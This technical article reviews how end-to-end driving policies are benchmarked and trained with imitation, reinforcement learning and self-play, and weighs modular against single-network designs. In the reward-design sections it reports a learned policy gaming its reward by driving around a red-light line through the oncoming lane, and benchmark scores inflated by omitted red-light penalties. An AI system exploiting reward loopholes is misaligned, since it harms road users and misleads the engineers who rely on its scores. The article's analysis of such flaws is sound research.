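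NVIDIA also claims that adding simulated drives to road data reduces the variance of important road measurements by up to 83%. At best, this would give the same precision as about six times as much road driving. Lower variance would not correct for a simulator that consistently misrepresents the road.

The other road users are a further source of error. Cars controlled by a network can react, unlike replayed cars, but they don't always react sensibly. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) tested one such network, TrafficBots V1.5, on 4,393 scenes. The network normally controls every car, including the ego vehicle. When the ego vehicle followed its recorded path instead, the simulation became noticeably less realistic in about 25% of scenes. In one, the ego vehicle stopped for a yellow light and the car behind drove into it. A policy that stopped correctly in that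 test would be recorded as having a collision, and training in the same simulation might teach a policy not to stop.

### Asking people to rate the plan

In an unusual scene, the human driver's recorded path may be only one of several good responses, or not a good one. Waymo had people rate alternative paths for WOD-E2E, its dataset of rare scenes, and a new plan gets a score out of 10 based on those ratings. A policy can therefore score well by passing a fallen branch on the opposite side from the human driver, which a distance measure would count as a large error.

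Rating planned paths is still an open-loop test. A rater can recognize that a path gives a cyclist too little room, but the test doesn't show what the cyclist or the policy would have done next. The scores are also hard to translate into safety, because the difference between HMVLM's 7.74 and AutoVLA's 7.56 could come from many slightly awkward plans or a few dangerous ones.

Waymo has automated some of this judgement for its own cars. It describes a separate AI system, the Critic, that looks for poor driving, including braking that passengers would find uncomfortable, in simulation and in millions of road miles each week. Waymo says it keeps the Critic separate so that the driving system does not evaluate its own driving.

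### Where the leading systems score

The scales in this table differ, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Strong learned system | Score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | TFv6 | 94.7 | 96.6 for a rule-based expert with the simulator's internal data |
| NAVSIM, first version | DriveZero | 94.8 | 94.8 for the human |
| NAVSIM, second version, hard scenes | CLAP-AD | 38.0 | 23.1 for TransFuser |
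| HUGSIM | DrivoR | 35.7 | 23.7 for camera-only TransFuser |
| AlpaSim | Alpamayo 2 Super | 1.50 | 0.73 for Alpamayo 1 |

DriveZero has since beaten the HUGSIM result, and Aghajanzadeh and colleagues note that networks with larger image models score higher than theirs on the second version of NAVSIM.

The first two tests can barely separate good systems any more. Kirby and colleagues report that on the first version of NAVSIM, the best camera-based networks now outscore PDM-Closed, which gets only 89.1 even with exact information about the scene. But TFv6, which comes within two points of the expert on Bench2Drive's short routes, scored only 62 on CARLA routes of about 2 km and did far worse in its developers' tests on 12 km routes. The low scores on the second version of NAVSIM and on HUGSIM also suggest that driving is still difficult once the car has left the recorded path.

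Many published networks use separate weights for each benchmark, which makes a high score less informative about driving in general. KE:SAI tests one set of weights on six benchmarks, without tuning for any of them, and reports results on par with the best published policies trained only by imitation. This is better evidence of general ability than a record score on one benchmark.

### A sensible order of tests

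A careful team would start with the cheap tests and use them mainly to reject policies.

1. **Recorded drives.** The team measures errors separately for turns, stops and lane changes, and runs a program without cameras on the same clips. A policy that can't beat that program has a problem. One that does has earned the next test and nothing more.
2. **Altered inputs.** Engineers blank the cameras, change the speed input, and insert a braking car while leaving the speed correct. If the plan barely responds to the braking car, they should stop here. If it does respond, they can conclude that the policy uses the scene, though not that it uses it well.
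3. **Single plans from recorded and displaced positions.** Good scores on both support the claim that the policy usually plans a safe next few seconds, including when the car is slightly off course.
4. **Closed-loop simulation.** The policy drives through reconstructed streets for realistic images, and through long CARLA routes for reacting traffic and accumulated errors. The team trains it several times with different random seeds, since NoCrash showed how much these matter, and checks how long the car stands still and whether anything other than the policy is steering. Success shows that the policy can recover from its own mistakes in the kinds of scene the simulators contain.
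5. **A check on the simulator.** Engineers run older policies whose performance on the road they already know. If the simulator ranks them in a different order from the road, the results of the fourth step don't carry over. PilotNet's simulator would have failed this check in 2019, when its scores rose as the car became less stable.
6. **Real cars.** The policy runs in shadow mode, then drives on a closed course, then on public roads with a safety driver. The team can now estimate how often a person has to take over on those roads and in those conditions. Removing the person requires evidence about rare crashes, which takes far more driving than any test team can do in a few weeks.

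## Improving on human demonstrations with reinforcement learning and self-play

A policy trained only on recordings of good driving learns almost nothing about crashes, because the recorded drivers rarely crashed. Reinforcement learning can add this information through a reward that penalizes collisions no human demonstrated. The reward can also favour manoeuvres that no human in the data tried. To train this way, engineers need a simulator in which the policy can crash, other road users that behave believably, and a reward that is higher for good driving than for bad.

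### Writing a reward for driving

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ rₜ

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count less. With five steps per second and γ = 0.99, a reward ten seconds away counts about 61% as much as an immediate one.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) give a typical reward in full. They trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The table lists the main terms at their highest weights, where v is the car's speed in metres per second.

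| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the next waypoint on the route | +0.25 |
| Hitting another vehicle | −(1 + 0.1v) |
| Hitting the edge of the road | −(1 + 0.1v) |
| Crossing the stop line at a red light | −1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering harder than 3 m/s² | −0.01 per tenth of a second |

Smaller terms in the reward favour staying near the lane centre, pointing along the lane and keeping moving. Waypoints are about five seconds apart, so the penalty for a collision at 10 m/s equals the reward for reaching waypoints over 40 seconds. A collision also ends the drive, so the car receives no further reward.

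Reward terms are hard to choose well. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications and found flaws in nearly all of their reward functions. In 13 of the publications, the reward combined the outcomes that matter with hints about how to drive, such as a penalty for changing lanes. That penalty would discourage a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

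The harm from penalizing lane changes depends on the penalty's weight relative to the collision penalty. Suppose the reward function subtracts 1 point for a lane change and 100 for a collision, and the pedestrian has a 0.5% chance of stepping into the lane. Staying in the lane loses 0.5 points on average and moving over loses 1, so the best policy under this reward is to stay. With a collision penalty of 1,000, staying would lose 5 points on average, and the best policy would be to move over.

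Knox and colleagues also recommend checking how much risk a reward function permits. Suppose a car gains 1 point per kilometre and loses 1,000 per crash. A car that crashes every 2,000 km would still score higher than a parked car, which scores zero. American drivers average about 800,000 km per police-reported crash, according to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025). The penalty would have to be about 800,000 points for a parked car to outscore every driver who crashes more often than that.

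A policy can also exploit a loophole in its reward. In Tartu, Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA. Each red light was represented as a line across the lane entering the intersection, and in about 16% of the violations the policy avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane.

### Adding a reward to imitation

Engineers can keep the reward simple if imitation takes care of everything except safety. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, did this at Waymo and Google with a method called BC-SAC, which maximises

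E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] + λ E[log π(a|s)]

The first part is the expected reward when the policy drives in simulation. The second is the behavior cloning objective for a policy that outputs probabilities, and it increases as the policy gives a higher probability to the action a that the human took in situation s. The constant λ sets the balance between the two parts. The policy learns from both parts in situations similar to those in the recordings, and mainly from the reward in other situations.

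The reward has only two terms. The first penalises closeness to other vehicles and equals min(d − 1, 0), where d is the gap in metres, so it is zero beyond a metre and −0.6 at 40 cm. The second is a similar penalty for being near or beyond the edge of the road. These gradual penalties led to fewer failures than a single penalty at the moment of collision.

The data came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, split into ten-second scenes. The other road users repeated their recorded movements. The policies in the table trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes, chosen with the difficulty scores that Bronstein and colleagues developed. A failure means colliding or driving off the road.

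| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than the better imitation method and 55% less often than behavior cloning. Over all scenes, it did no better than imitation with practice in simulation. It also covered less distance, and a slower car has less opportunity to hit something in ten seconds. In a separate test, a small reward for progress made the car cover much more distance without making it much less safe, but a large reward made the driving worse.

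Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of BC-SAC and 40 of the better imitation method. In 15 of the BC-SAC failures and 6 of the imitation failures, the policy's car departed from the recording and a replayed car ran into it, where a real driver might have braked. Another 7 of the BC-SAC failures, but none of the imitation failures, came from encroaching on another lane or merging badly. The reward had no term for lanes, so the policy could learn about them only from the human driving.

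Roach, a 2021 system, used reinforcement learning to train the teacher instead. DriveZero reports that a privileged expert learned to drive in CARLA by trial and error, and a single-camera policy then learned to copy it. A learned expert can supply a probability for every action, which gives the student more information than the single action of a hand-written autopilot.

RAD (2025) applies reinforcement learning to a camera-based policy in streets reconstructed by Gaussian splatting. The images are realistic but slow to produce, which limits what the policy can learn in these scenes, because reinforcement learning often needs billions of steps. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) measured a much simpler renderer at about 1,000 times the speed of HUGSIM, which also uses Gaussian splatting.

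### Replacing the demonstrations

Wayve had already tested lane following without demonstrations in 2018, in *Learning to Drive in a Day*. (KE:SAI reused the title in 2026 for its imitation method.) The reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took over. This distance is easy to measure, but a person has to intervene after every serious mistake.

In self-play, the learning policy makes its mistakes in a simulator, where copies of it control the other road users. At first they crash constantly. As the policy improves, so do the other road users, and the situations become harder without anyone designing them.

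*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest published example, GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple. It runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, on altered versions of eight artificial maps. Every road user receives its own random reward weights, so some drive cautiously, some tend to run red lights and a few will drive against traffic. The policy isn't given other road users' weights or destinations, so it has to cope with unpredictable drivers.

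Most simulated driving, like most recorded driving, is uneventful. The training program therefore discards the steps in which the chosen action turned out about as well as expected, up to 80% of the total.

A full run covers 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a computer with eight graphics processors. At the reported price of less than $5 per million km, a run costs less than $8,000. The network has six million weights and receives a map and the positions and speeds of nearby road users, but no camera images.

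The policy, trained without any human driving data, beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks. On nuPlan, it scored 93.8 in traffic that reacts to the car, compared with 92.1 for the rule-based PDM-Closed. In 44,097 scenes based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that the policy was at fault and could have avoided the collision in only five of these. In most of the others, the car started the scene overlapping another road user or a simulated car drove into it. The nuPlan and Waymo benchmarks use real maps that were not used in training. The third benchmark, CARLA, is a weaker test of transfer because the training maps were altered CARLA maps.

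In its own simulator, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, almost four times the distance between police-reported crashes for American drivers. The other drivers in the simulator were copies of the policy, so these figures don't show that it is four times as safe as a person.

Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW's approach with a network about a tenth as large and 57 years of simulated driving. Their policy got a driving score of 29 on CARLA's leaderboard routes, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW, although it collided with other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely. It lost many points at red lights and stop signs. Most of the red-light violations occurred because the training reward only penalized crossing the line on red, while CARLA also penalizes a car that has crossed the line but hasn't fully entered the intersection when the light changes.

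CaRL, another 2025 system, also learns to drive without human demonstrations. Its reward is mainly for progress along the route, with deductions for infractions. It scored 93.9 on nuPlan in replayed traffic and 93.1 in reacting traffic, so a long list of reward terms seems unnecessary, at least for this benchmark.

### Gigapixel: self-play for a camera-based policy

A network that processes images needs far more computing per step than GIGAFLOW's, which makes billions of steps of trial and error impractical. In June 2026, Rowe and colleagues introduced Gigapixel, which uses reinforcement learning only for a small teacher:

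1. **The teacher learns by self-play.** A network with 2.7 million weights follows GIGAFLOW's method in 335,000 twenty-second scenes taken from nuPlan. It gets the positions of lanes and road users directly from the simulator.
2. **The student learns from the teacher.** The student has the design of DrivoR, the planner that generates and scores 64 trajectories. It drives through simple pictures in which vehicles are boxes, lanes are flat strips and traffic lights are small spheres. At each point in the drive, the software copies the simulation and lets the teacher continue from there, and the student learns to plan the path the teacher took.
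3. **The student adapts to real images.** The software draws recorded scenes in the simple style, so that each real photograph has a matching picture. The image-processing part of the network learns to produce the same internal features and the same plan from the photograph as from the picture. The planning part stays fixed.

Rowe and colleagues call the second step self-play DAgger. The student controls every vehicle, whereas in ordinary DAgger it controls one car and the others follow recordings or rules. Every vehicle therefore provides training examples, and the traffic changes as the student improves. In a comparison using a smaller network, self-play DAgger reached a good driving score in about 1/3,000 of the steps that reinforcement learning from images needed.

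On HUGSIM, the resulting policy scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same planner trained on human trajectories. But DrivoR scored 38.1 when its training also included simulated recovery data, so most of the gap may be due to the lack of recovery examples in the ordinary recordings.

Tests with a version that outputs a single trajectory suggest the same thing:

| How the student learned to plan | HUGSIM score |
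|---|---|
| From human trajectories | 20.7 |
| By copying the teacher, without driving itself | 18.6 |
| DAgger, controlling one car | 30.1 |
| DAgger, controlling every vehicle | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from letting the student drive and correcting its actions in the situations it reached. Populating the traffic with copies of the student added about 3 points.

In HUGSIM's hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause a collision, the self-play policy scored 21.6, while the policy trained on human trajectories scored 32.5. Rowe and colleagues found that the human-trained policy often drove fast enough to escape the aggressive cars, while the self-play policy gave way and got stuck. Over the whole test, the self-play policy collided at an average of 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the human-trained policy. An impact at the higher speed has about seven times the energy, so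 the score does not fully reflect an important advantage of the cautious policy. The simplified world also leaves out debris, weather and unusual obstacles, so the student can't learn about them there.

### DriveZero and what it means to outscore a recording

DriveZero, a camera-based system that the carmaker Xiaomi released in September 2026, learned from a privileged expert called DriveRL. On nuPlan, this expert outscored the human drives that provided its training scenes. DriveRL needs exact information about the scene, so this result doesn't apply to the camera-based policy.

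The DriveZero team gives DriveRL's reward for an ordinary step as

r = g + (q₁ × q₂ × … × q₆) / 110

The goal bonus g is 0.5 when the car first reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. The six scores q range from 0 to 1 and cover lane crossing, distance from the lane centre, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to a possible collision, and speeding. The formula multiplies them, so six scores of 0.9 give only 0.53, a single zero makes the product zero, and a comfortable ride can't make up for speeding. A collision has a penalty of 1 and leaving the road has a base penalty of 2, and either event ends the drive.

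Training took about 21 hours on 96 GPUs. In half of the scenes, the other cars replayed their recorded movements. In the other half, most followed the Intelligent Driver Model, the rule-based formula that also controls nuPlan's reactive traffic.

| Driver on nuPlan's standard scenes | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 93.5 | 80.3 |
| Flow Planner, trained by imitation | 90.4 | 83.3 |
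| PDM-Closed, hand-written rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| CaRL, reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 93.1 |
| DriveRL, reinforcement learning | 95.2 | 94.3 |

Replayed traffic gives the fairer comparison because the human recording can't react. In replayed traffic, DriveRL led the human recording by 1.6 points on the standard scenes, 4.0 on a set of hard scenes and 0.5 on a random set.

Even that lead depends on nuPlan's scoring, which leaves out red-light violations. DriveRL's reward has no term for them either. In smaller training runs, the DriveZero team measured how often the policy ran a red light in scenes where the human had obeyed it. Adding a penalty for this cut the rate from 3.9% to 2.0%, but nuPlan scores in replayed traffic fell by 1.2 to 3.1 points. If stopping at red lights lowered DriveRL's score by a similar amount, most of its lead over the humans would disappear.

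DriveRL also outscored the human on NAVSIM, by 95.8 to 94.8. It made more progress (91.5 against 87.5) but had a slightly lower collision score (99.8 against 100). DriveZero shows scenes where the camera-based policy drives on while the human hesitates on what looks like a clear road. Some of those drivers may have been overcautious, but others may have noticed something the recording's labels leave out, in which case the benchmark would reward the policy for missing it.

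A higher score than the recording therefore shows that the policy fits the benchmark's formula better over a few seconds, but doesn't show that it crashes less often than a person. The standard nuPlan set contains less than five hours of driving, which the human drivers completed on real roads, where mistakes could have had real consequences.

The expert was more useful as a source of alternative demonstrations. On NAVSIM, a small version of DriveZero scored 93.9 when trained on human trajectories and 93.6 when trained on DriveRL's. It scored 94.4 when DriveRL also drove from the same starting positions to destinations not shown in the recordings. The differences are small, but they suggest the variety of the expert's trajectories mattered more than their quality.

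DriveZero scored 39.4 on HUGSIM, close to Gigapixel's 38.5, although DriveZero's student never drove during training. Additional simulated scenes raised DriveZero's score to 46.6. Good closed-loop results are therefore possible without self-play DAgger, though the two systems use different image networks.

### Driving safely but unlike people

When copies of one policy train together, they can develop habits that human drivers don't share. Sisask and colleagues sent two cars towards an intersection or roundabout in 63 tests, one on the main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the tests the car on the main road gave way to the other. Hiding the give-way lines from the policy changed which car gave way in only one test. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning the priority rule, and a human on the side road would not expect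 a car with priority to stop.

The policy was equally inconsistent with pedestrians. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it drove in front of them in 15% of tests and passed behind them in 71%. The reward had no term for yielding, so a better reward could change some of this behavior. But Sisask and colleagues say they have not yet found a general rule for deciding whether a car yielded correctly, which makes such a reward hard to write.

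*SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. A common remedy is to train a model of human driving, π_human, and maximise

E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] − β KL(π, π_human)

The KL term measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ from the human model's, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that difference. In SPACeR, the human model is a large model trained on human driving.

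The amount of human data can be small. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) found that, with 100 training maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving cut the rate of at-fault collisions from 28.9% to 16.8% in traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model. Adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%. Using more maps improved safety more than adding human demonstrations did, with the rate falling to 3.8% with 50,000 maps and no human data. The better reason for adding human data is to make the car's behavior easier for people to predict, which a collision rate doesn't measure.

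*TerraZero* (2026) argues the opposite, that an imitation term ties the policy to the recorded driving and keeps self-play from exploring beyond it. That is a drawback if the aim is to improve on human driving. But a car gains little from a better convention for, say, who goes first at an intersection if nobody else on the road follows it.

Benchmarks may also understate the benefit of self-play. DriveRL normally controls only one car in training, and letting it control up to ten others raised its average nuPlan score only from 93.0 to 93.1. Xiaomi still used self-play for the version in its test cars, because replayed and rule-based traffic doesn't respond as real drivers do. nuPlan's traffic is also rule-based, so its scores don't measure how well a policy handles more natural responses. A Xiaomi demonstration video shows the system driving on a crowded city road, but it can't establish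 how often a person would have to take over.

### What still comes from human driving

Of the systems trained without demonstrations, GIGAFLOW is the least dependent on recordings, since it uses artificial maps and random destinations. It also never has to interpret an image. The systems that produce camera-based policies take much more from human driving:

| System | What it still takes from recordings |
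|---|---|
| DriveRL | Starting scenes, some of the traffic, and training goals based on where the human went |
| Gigapixel | Starting scenes, the movements of pedestrians and cyclists, and real images for the final step |
| DriveZero | Camera images taken along the human's route, and the scenes in which DriveRL demonstrates |

DriveRL doesn't copy the human's steering or speed, but its goal is a point on the human's future path, which indicates roughly where a sensible driver would go. "No human demonstrations" is therefore an accurate description of its training targets, but a less accurate description of everything the policy learns from.

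Self-play could make some recordings of human driving unnecessary. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy to a new city by self-play on the city's map, without any recordings from that city. Other developers use both self-play and human driving data. The truck company PlusAI (2026) describes its self-play as "anchored in real miles" and uses a separate safety layer to check the policy's planned paths. Rowe and colleagues left out human trajectories to test self-play alone, but they also expect the best policies for real roads to combine self-play with human data.

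## Deciding how much to leave to one network

Whether a driving network learns by imitation or by reinforcement learning, its developers have to decide how much of the driving to leave to it. The options form a range, and companies have settled at different points along it:

- **A modular stack.** Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, is closest to this end. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, along with written safety rules that no network has to learn.
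- **Learned modules with joint training.** Waymo's driving system has three, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. One combines camera and lidar (laser scanner) data to locate objects quickly, another uses a vision-language model to interpret unusual scenes, and the third plans from the output of both. In training, errors in the plan correct all three.
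- **One network with a separate checker or backup.** NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end network with a conventional stack. Waymo also belongs here, because a separate layer checks its modules' plans.
- **One network alone.** Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy, in the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), describes one giant network that takes in all the sensor data and outputs the next action.

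Wayve comes close to relying on a single network. It trains one model for the whole task, but its diagram of the system also includes a "safety expert sub-system". Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, not how many parts it has.

### Lidar and maps are separate questions

Tesla drives with cameras alone and without high-definition maps, while Waymo uses cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps. If one company has fewer crashes, that alone doesn't show whether the network design, the sensors or the maps made the difference.

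An end-to-end network can use different combinations of sensors, and it can also take a map as an input. Wayve designs its end-to-end system to work with many kinds of sensor, and TransFuser combines cameras with lidar. Waymo says it uses lidar because it measures shapes precisely, radar because it works in heavy rain and fog, and maps because they help where visibility is poor.

### The case for one network

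The first argument is that fixed interfaces discard information. If a perception module outputs only a pedestrian's position, size and speed, the planner gets no indication that she is looking at her phone. Bojarski and colleagues avoided such interfaces in PilotNet for this reason. Their example is a road near their office, so heavily patched that hand-written rules would probably have failed to find the lane.

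Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, agrees that nobody can list all the variables a good driver needs. But Waymo still uses separate modules, which learn in training what information to pass to each other. The difficulty of listing the variables is therefore a stronger argument against hand-designed formats for that information than against modules.

Errors also pass from one module to the next. If the perception module labels a plastic bag as a rock, the planner will brake for it. The perception module could send probabilities instead, but Elluswamy says this doesn't work very well in practice. Joint training partly solves the problem, since the planner can learn which detections are unreliable. A single network can make the same mistake in its early layers, where it is harder to see.

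Elluswamy's third argument is that trade-offs are hard to write as rules. In one of his examples, a car can drive through a giant puddle or go around it in the oncoming lane, which is clear for a long way ahead. A rule against entering the oncoming lane would wrongly send the car through the puddle, and engineers would need exceptions for countless similar cases. In a 2025 talk, he said Tesla had once preferred modules because they were easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult".

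Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, draw the opposite conclusion. Shashua is Mobileye's chief executive. On a street lined with parked cars, driving slowly reduces the danger to a child who runs out but holds up other traffic. They want the balance between safety and delay to be explicit, so that society can set it through regulation. Training a network on human driving also sets a balance, but leaves it unstated. Learning seems the better choice for puddles, but the case for an explicit rule is stronger where other people bear the risk.

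Finally, a single objective lets the whole system improve as data is added. In a modular stack, better detection may not improve the driving until someone retunes the planner. Elluswamy says Tesla's first software for China drove there without any Chinese training data, and Wayve says it has tested its system in hundreds of cities without mapping them first. For China, Elluswamy's talk presents videos that Tesla selected, which show that the network can generalize but not how often it fails. Waymo's larger modules also improve with data, so a single network isn't the only design with this advantage.

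### The sample-complexity argument

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argued that an end-to-end system can need exponentially more data than a modular one. Suppose a system is allowed to fail in at most a fraction ε of situations. To tell it apart from a system that fails twice as often, engineers must see some failures, and even the worse system fails only once in 1/(2ε) situations on average. The test therefore needs on the order of 1/ε examples, and training probably needs far more.

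A modular system can avoid this if an accident requires several parts to fail at once. Let z₁ stand for the camera missing a car and z₂ for the radar missing it. Then

P(z₁ and z₂) ≤ c · P(z₁) · P(z₂)

where c is 1 if the failures are independent and larger if they tend to occur together.

Suppose c is 1 and neither detector misses a car in about 150,000 examples. Under the paper's formula, engineers can then be 95% confident that each misses at most one car in 10,000, and that both miss the same car at most once in 100 million. They would need about 1.2 billion failure-free examples to support the same figure for a single network without assuming independence.

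How often both sensors miss the same car depends heavily on c. If the radar misses a tenth of the cars that the camera misses, perhaps because both have trouble with the same unusual shapes, c is 1,000 and both miss one car in 100,000. Measuring c is also hard. To confirm by counting that the radar misses only one in 10,000 of the cars the camera misses, engineers would need tens of thousands of camera failures, and so hundreds of millions of ordinary examples, which means that most of the saving comes from assuming the two sensors fail independently.

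The argument also assumes that the system is no more likely to miss a car in a dangerous position than a car elsewhere. This is reasonable for ordinary cars, which look larger when they are close, but the system may miss an overturned truck across the lane directly ahead because it looks unusual. The argument further assumes that the system almost never fails while all its modules work, which leaves out any hazard that no module was built to handle.

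Defenders of end-to-end driving can also accept the mathematics without giving up their networks. Two end-to-end networks, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar, could provide the same redundancy. A single network can also have extra outputs, such as one for detected vehicles. *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) acknowledges that this output reduces the data an end-to-end network needs, because the network can learn about a rare vehicle from one parked beside the road.

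Newer theory suggests the gap is smaller, at least in one general setting. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) considers models that reach an answer in many steps. If the training data includes the intermediate steps, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on how many steps there are. If the data includes only the final answer, the number of examples grows at most linearly with the number of steps, not exponentially.

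### Mobileye's later case

In 2024, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz gave Mobileye's target as one failure per 10 million hours of driving, and calculated how long a fleet data engine might take to reach it. If 1,000 kinds of rare scene remain unsolved and each causes one failure per billion hours, the system fails once per million hours, and engineers have to fix 900 of them to reach the target. A million cars each driving an hour a day would at first reveal one failure per day.

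They estimate this would take around three years. But failures become rarer as engineers fix them, so under the estimate's own assumptions it would take about 2,300 days, or more than six years. They also point out that nobody knows how the rare cases are really distributed.

Two years later they argued that adding data is slower still. If error falls in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1, cutting it from one in 100 to one in a million takes 10⁴⁰ times as much data, according to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*. Their companion article, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), offers an explanation. Ordinary scenes often have several good answers, but a recording shows only one, so each ordinary example pushes the network's weights partly at random. A rare scene has to stand out from this noise, and its signal-to-noise ratio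 is roughly

p · √(T · d)

where p is the probability of the scene, T the number of training steps and d the number of input dimensions. A scene ten times rarer therefore needs 100 times as much training.

The proof concerns a small network and artificial data. The exponent of −0.1 comes from language models, where error measures prediction rather than crashes. Error fell faster on Li Auto's driving data, with an exponent of −0.188, but this was an open-loop error, which also measures prediction rather than crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say their analysis doesn't mean end-to-end learning can't work.

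Mobileye's remedy doesn't depend on modules either. Meteor, an AI agent, looks for kinds of scene in which a network keeps failing, such as those with pedestrians whose legs are hidden, then finds or generates more examples for training. Tesla's triggers serve much the same purpose for an end-to-end network. The argument is therefore much weaker against end-to-end design than against simply adding more ordinary recordings, where it is strong.

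Mobileye's case for redundancy is more persuasive. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes deciding by majority among three sensing systems that use different technologies. If each system is wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability at most 3cp², where c is 1 if the systems' errors are independent. If p is one in 10,000 and c is 1, the bound is three in 100 million for both missed and imaginary obstacles. If any one of the three systems could make the car brake, the car would miss fewer obstacles but brake needlessly about three times as often as a car with only one system.

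Voting doesn't work for plans, because three planners may propose three different paths. Mobileye instead uses a primary planner, a guardian that checks its plan, and a fallback that takes over if the guardian rejects it. The car goes wrong only if two of the three fail together, so this design also depends on their failures being independent.

### Finding a fault and fixing one behaviour

An advantage of Waymo's modules, as Understanding AI points out, is that engineers can test each one separately. If they know what objects are in a scene, they can check whether the sensor module found them. Nissan plans to use Wayve's system, which its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls the "most advanced" but "difficult to peer into", according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). The PilotNet team accepted the loss of detailed explanations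 in exchange for high performance.

Elluswamy replies that an end-to-end network can also output objects, road edges, a three-dimensional reconstruction and explanations in words. If the car parks too close to another, engineers can check whether it misjudged the distance. These outputs are clues, but they don't prove what caused the action. For example, Alpamayo 1.5's explanations often had little effect on its plans.

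Changing one behaviour is also harder in a network. Retraining it to make full stops, for example, may change how it drives in other situations. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua called end-to-end systems "an engineering nightmare" in this respect.

Elluswamy argues that the problem is worse in modular systems, where fixing one thing breaks another, and that a large enough network can learn all the cases together. Tesla also reruns old failures in a learned simulator. In one case, the earlier software had passed too close to a person walking a dog at night, and the new version left more room. Figures for how often a fix causes a new failure would settle the matter, but neither side gives them.

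Even a single network needs hand-written code to prepare its training data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz give the example of code that removes rolling stops from the recordings, and argue that mistakes in such code may be harder to find than mistakes in the driving software.

### Waymo's validation layer and NVIDIA's arbitration

Waymo's validation layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo describes the layer as a separate, AI-based system that draws on reinforcement learning and on reasoning inspired by generative AI. Because the layer is more than a short list of rules, Waymo has to validate it too.

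NVIDIA has two complete planners, a conventional stack and a learned reasoning stack. According to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special, each stack generates a trajectory, and an arbitration layer evaluates the trajectories in real time and selects one. The conventional stack has its own safety-certified perception. According to Stellar Moments' *Jensen Huang CES 2026 Keynote*, the learned stack drives when confidence is high and the conventional one when it is low.

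This gives the car an alternative plan whenever the arbiter rejects the learned one. But the network's confidence is likely to be low in unusual scenes, where hand-written planners also tend to do badly. Wayve's Vijay Badrinarayanan similarly objects that programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations its authors didn't foresee. A cautious stop may still be the best available choice, though not on a railway crossing. The arbiter also has to detect when the network's confidence is high but its plan is wrong.

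### What a checker can catch

A checker is best at catching plans that conflict with something it can measure. *SafetyNet* (2021) describes a learned planner with a rule-based fallback. The fallback usually took over because the planned path went off the road, touched another road user's predicted path, left too small a gap, or required impossible steering. In simulation, the fallback reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%.

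False alarms matter because the checker runs constantly. If it checks ten plans per second and wrongly rejects one in a million, it intervenes needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving.

A checker that shares the planner's perception can't catch a collision with an object that neither has detected. Suppose a network proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 km, and in a fifth of those cases the cause is an undetected object. A perfect checker with the same perception would still let through one dangerous path every 50,000 km. If the checker had its own sensing and missed only a tenth of those objects, it would let through one every 500,000 km.

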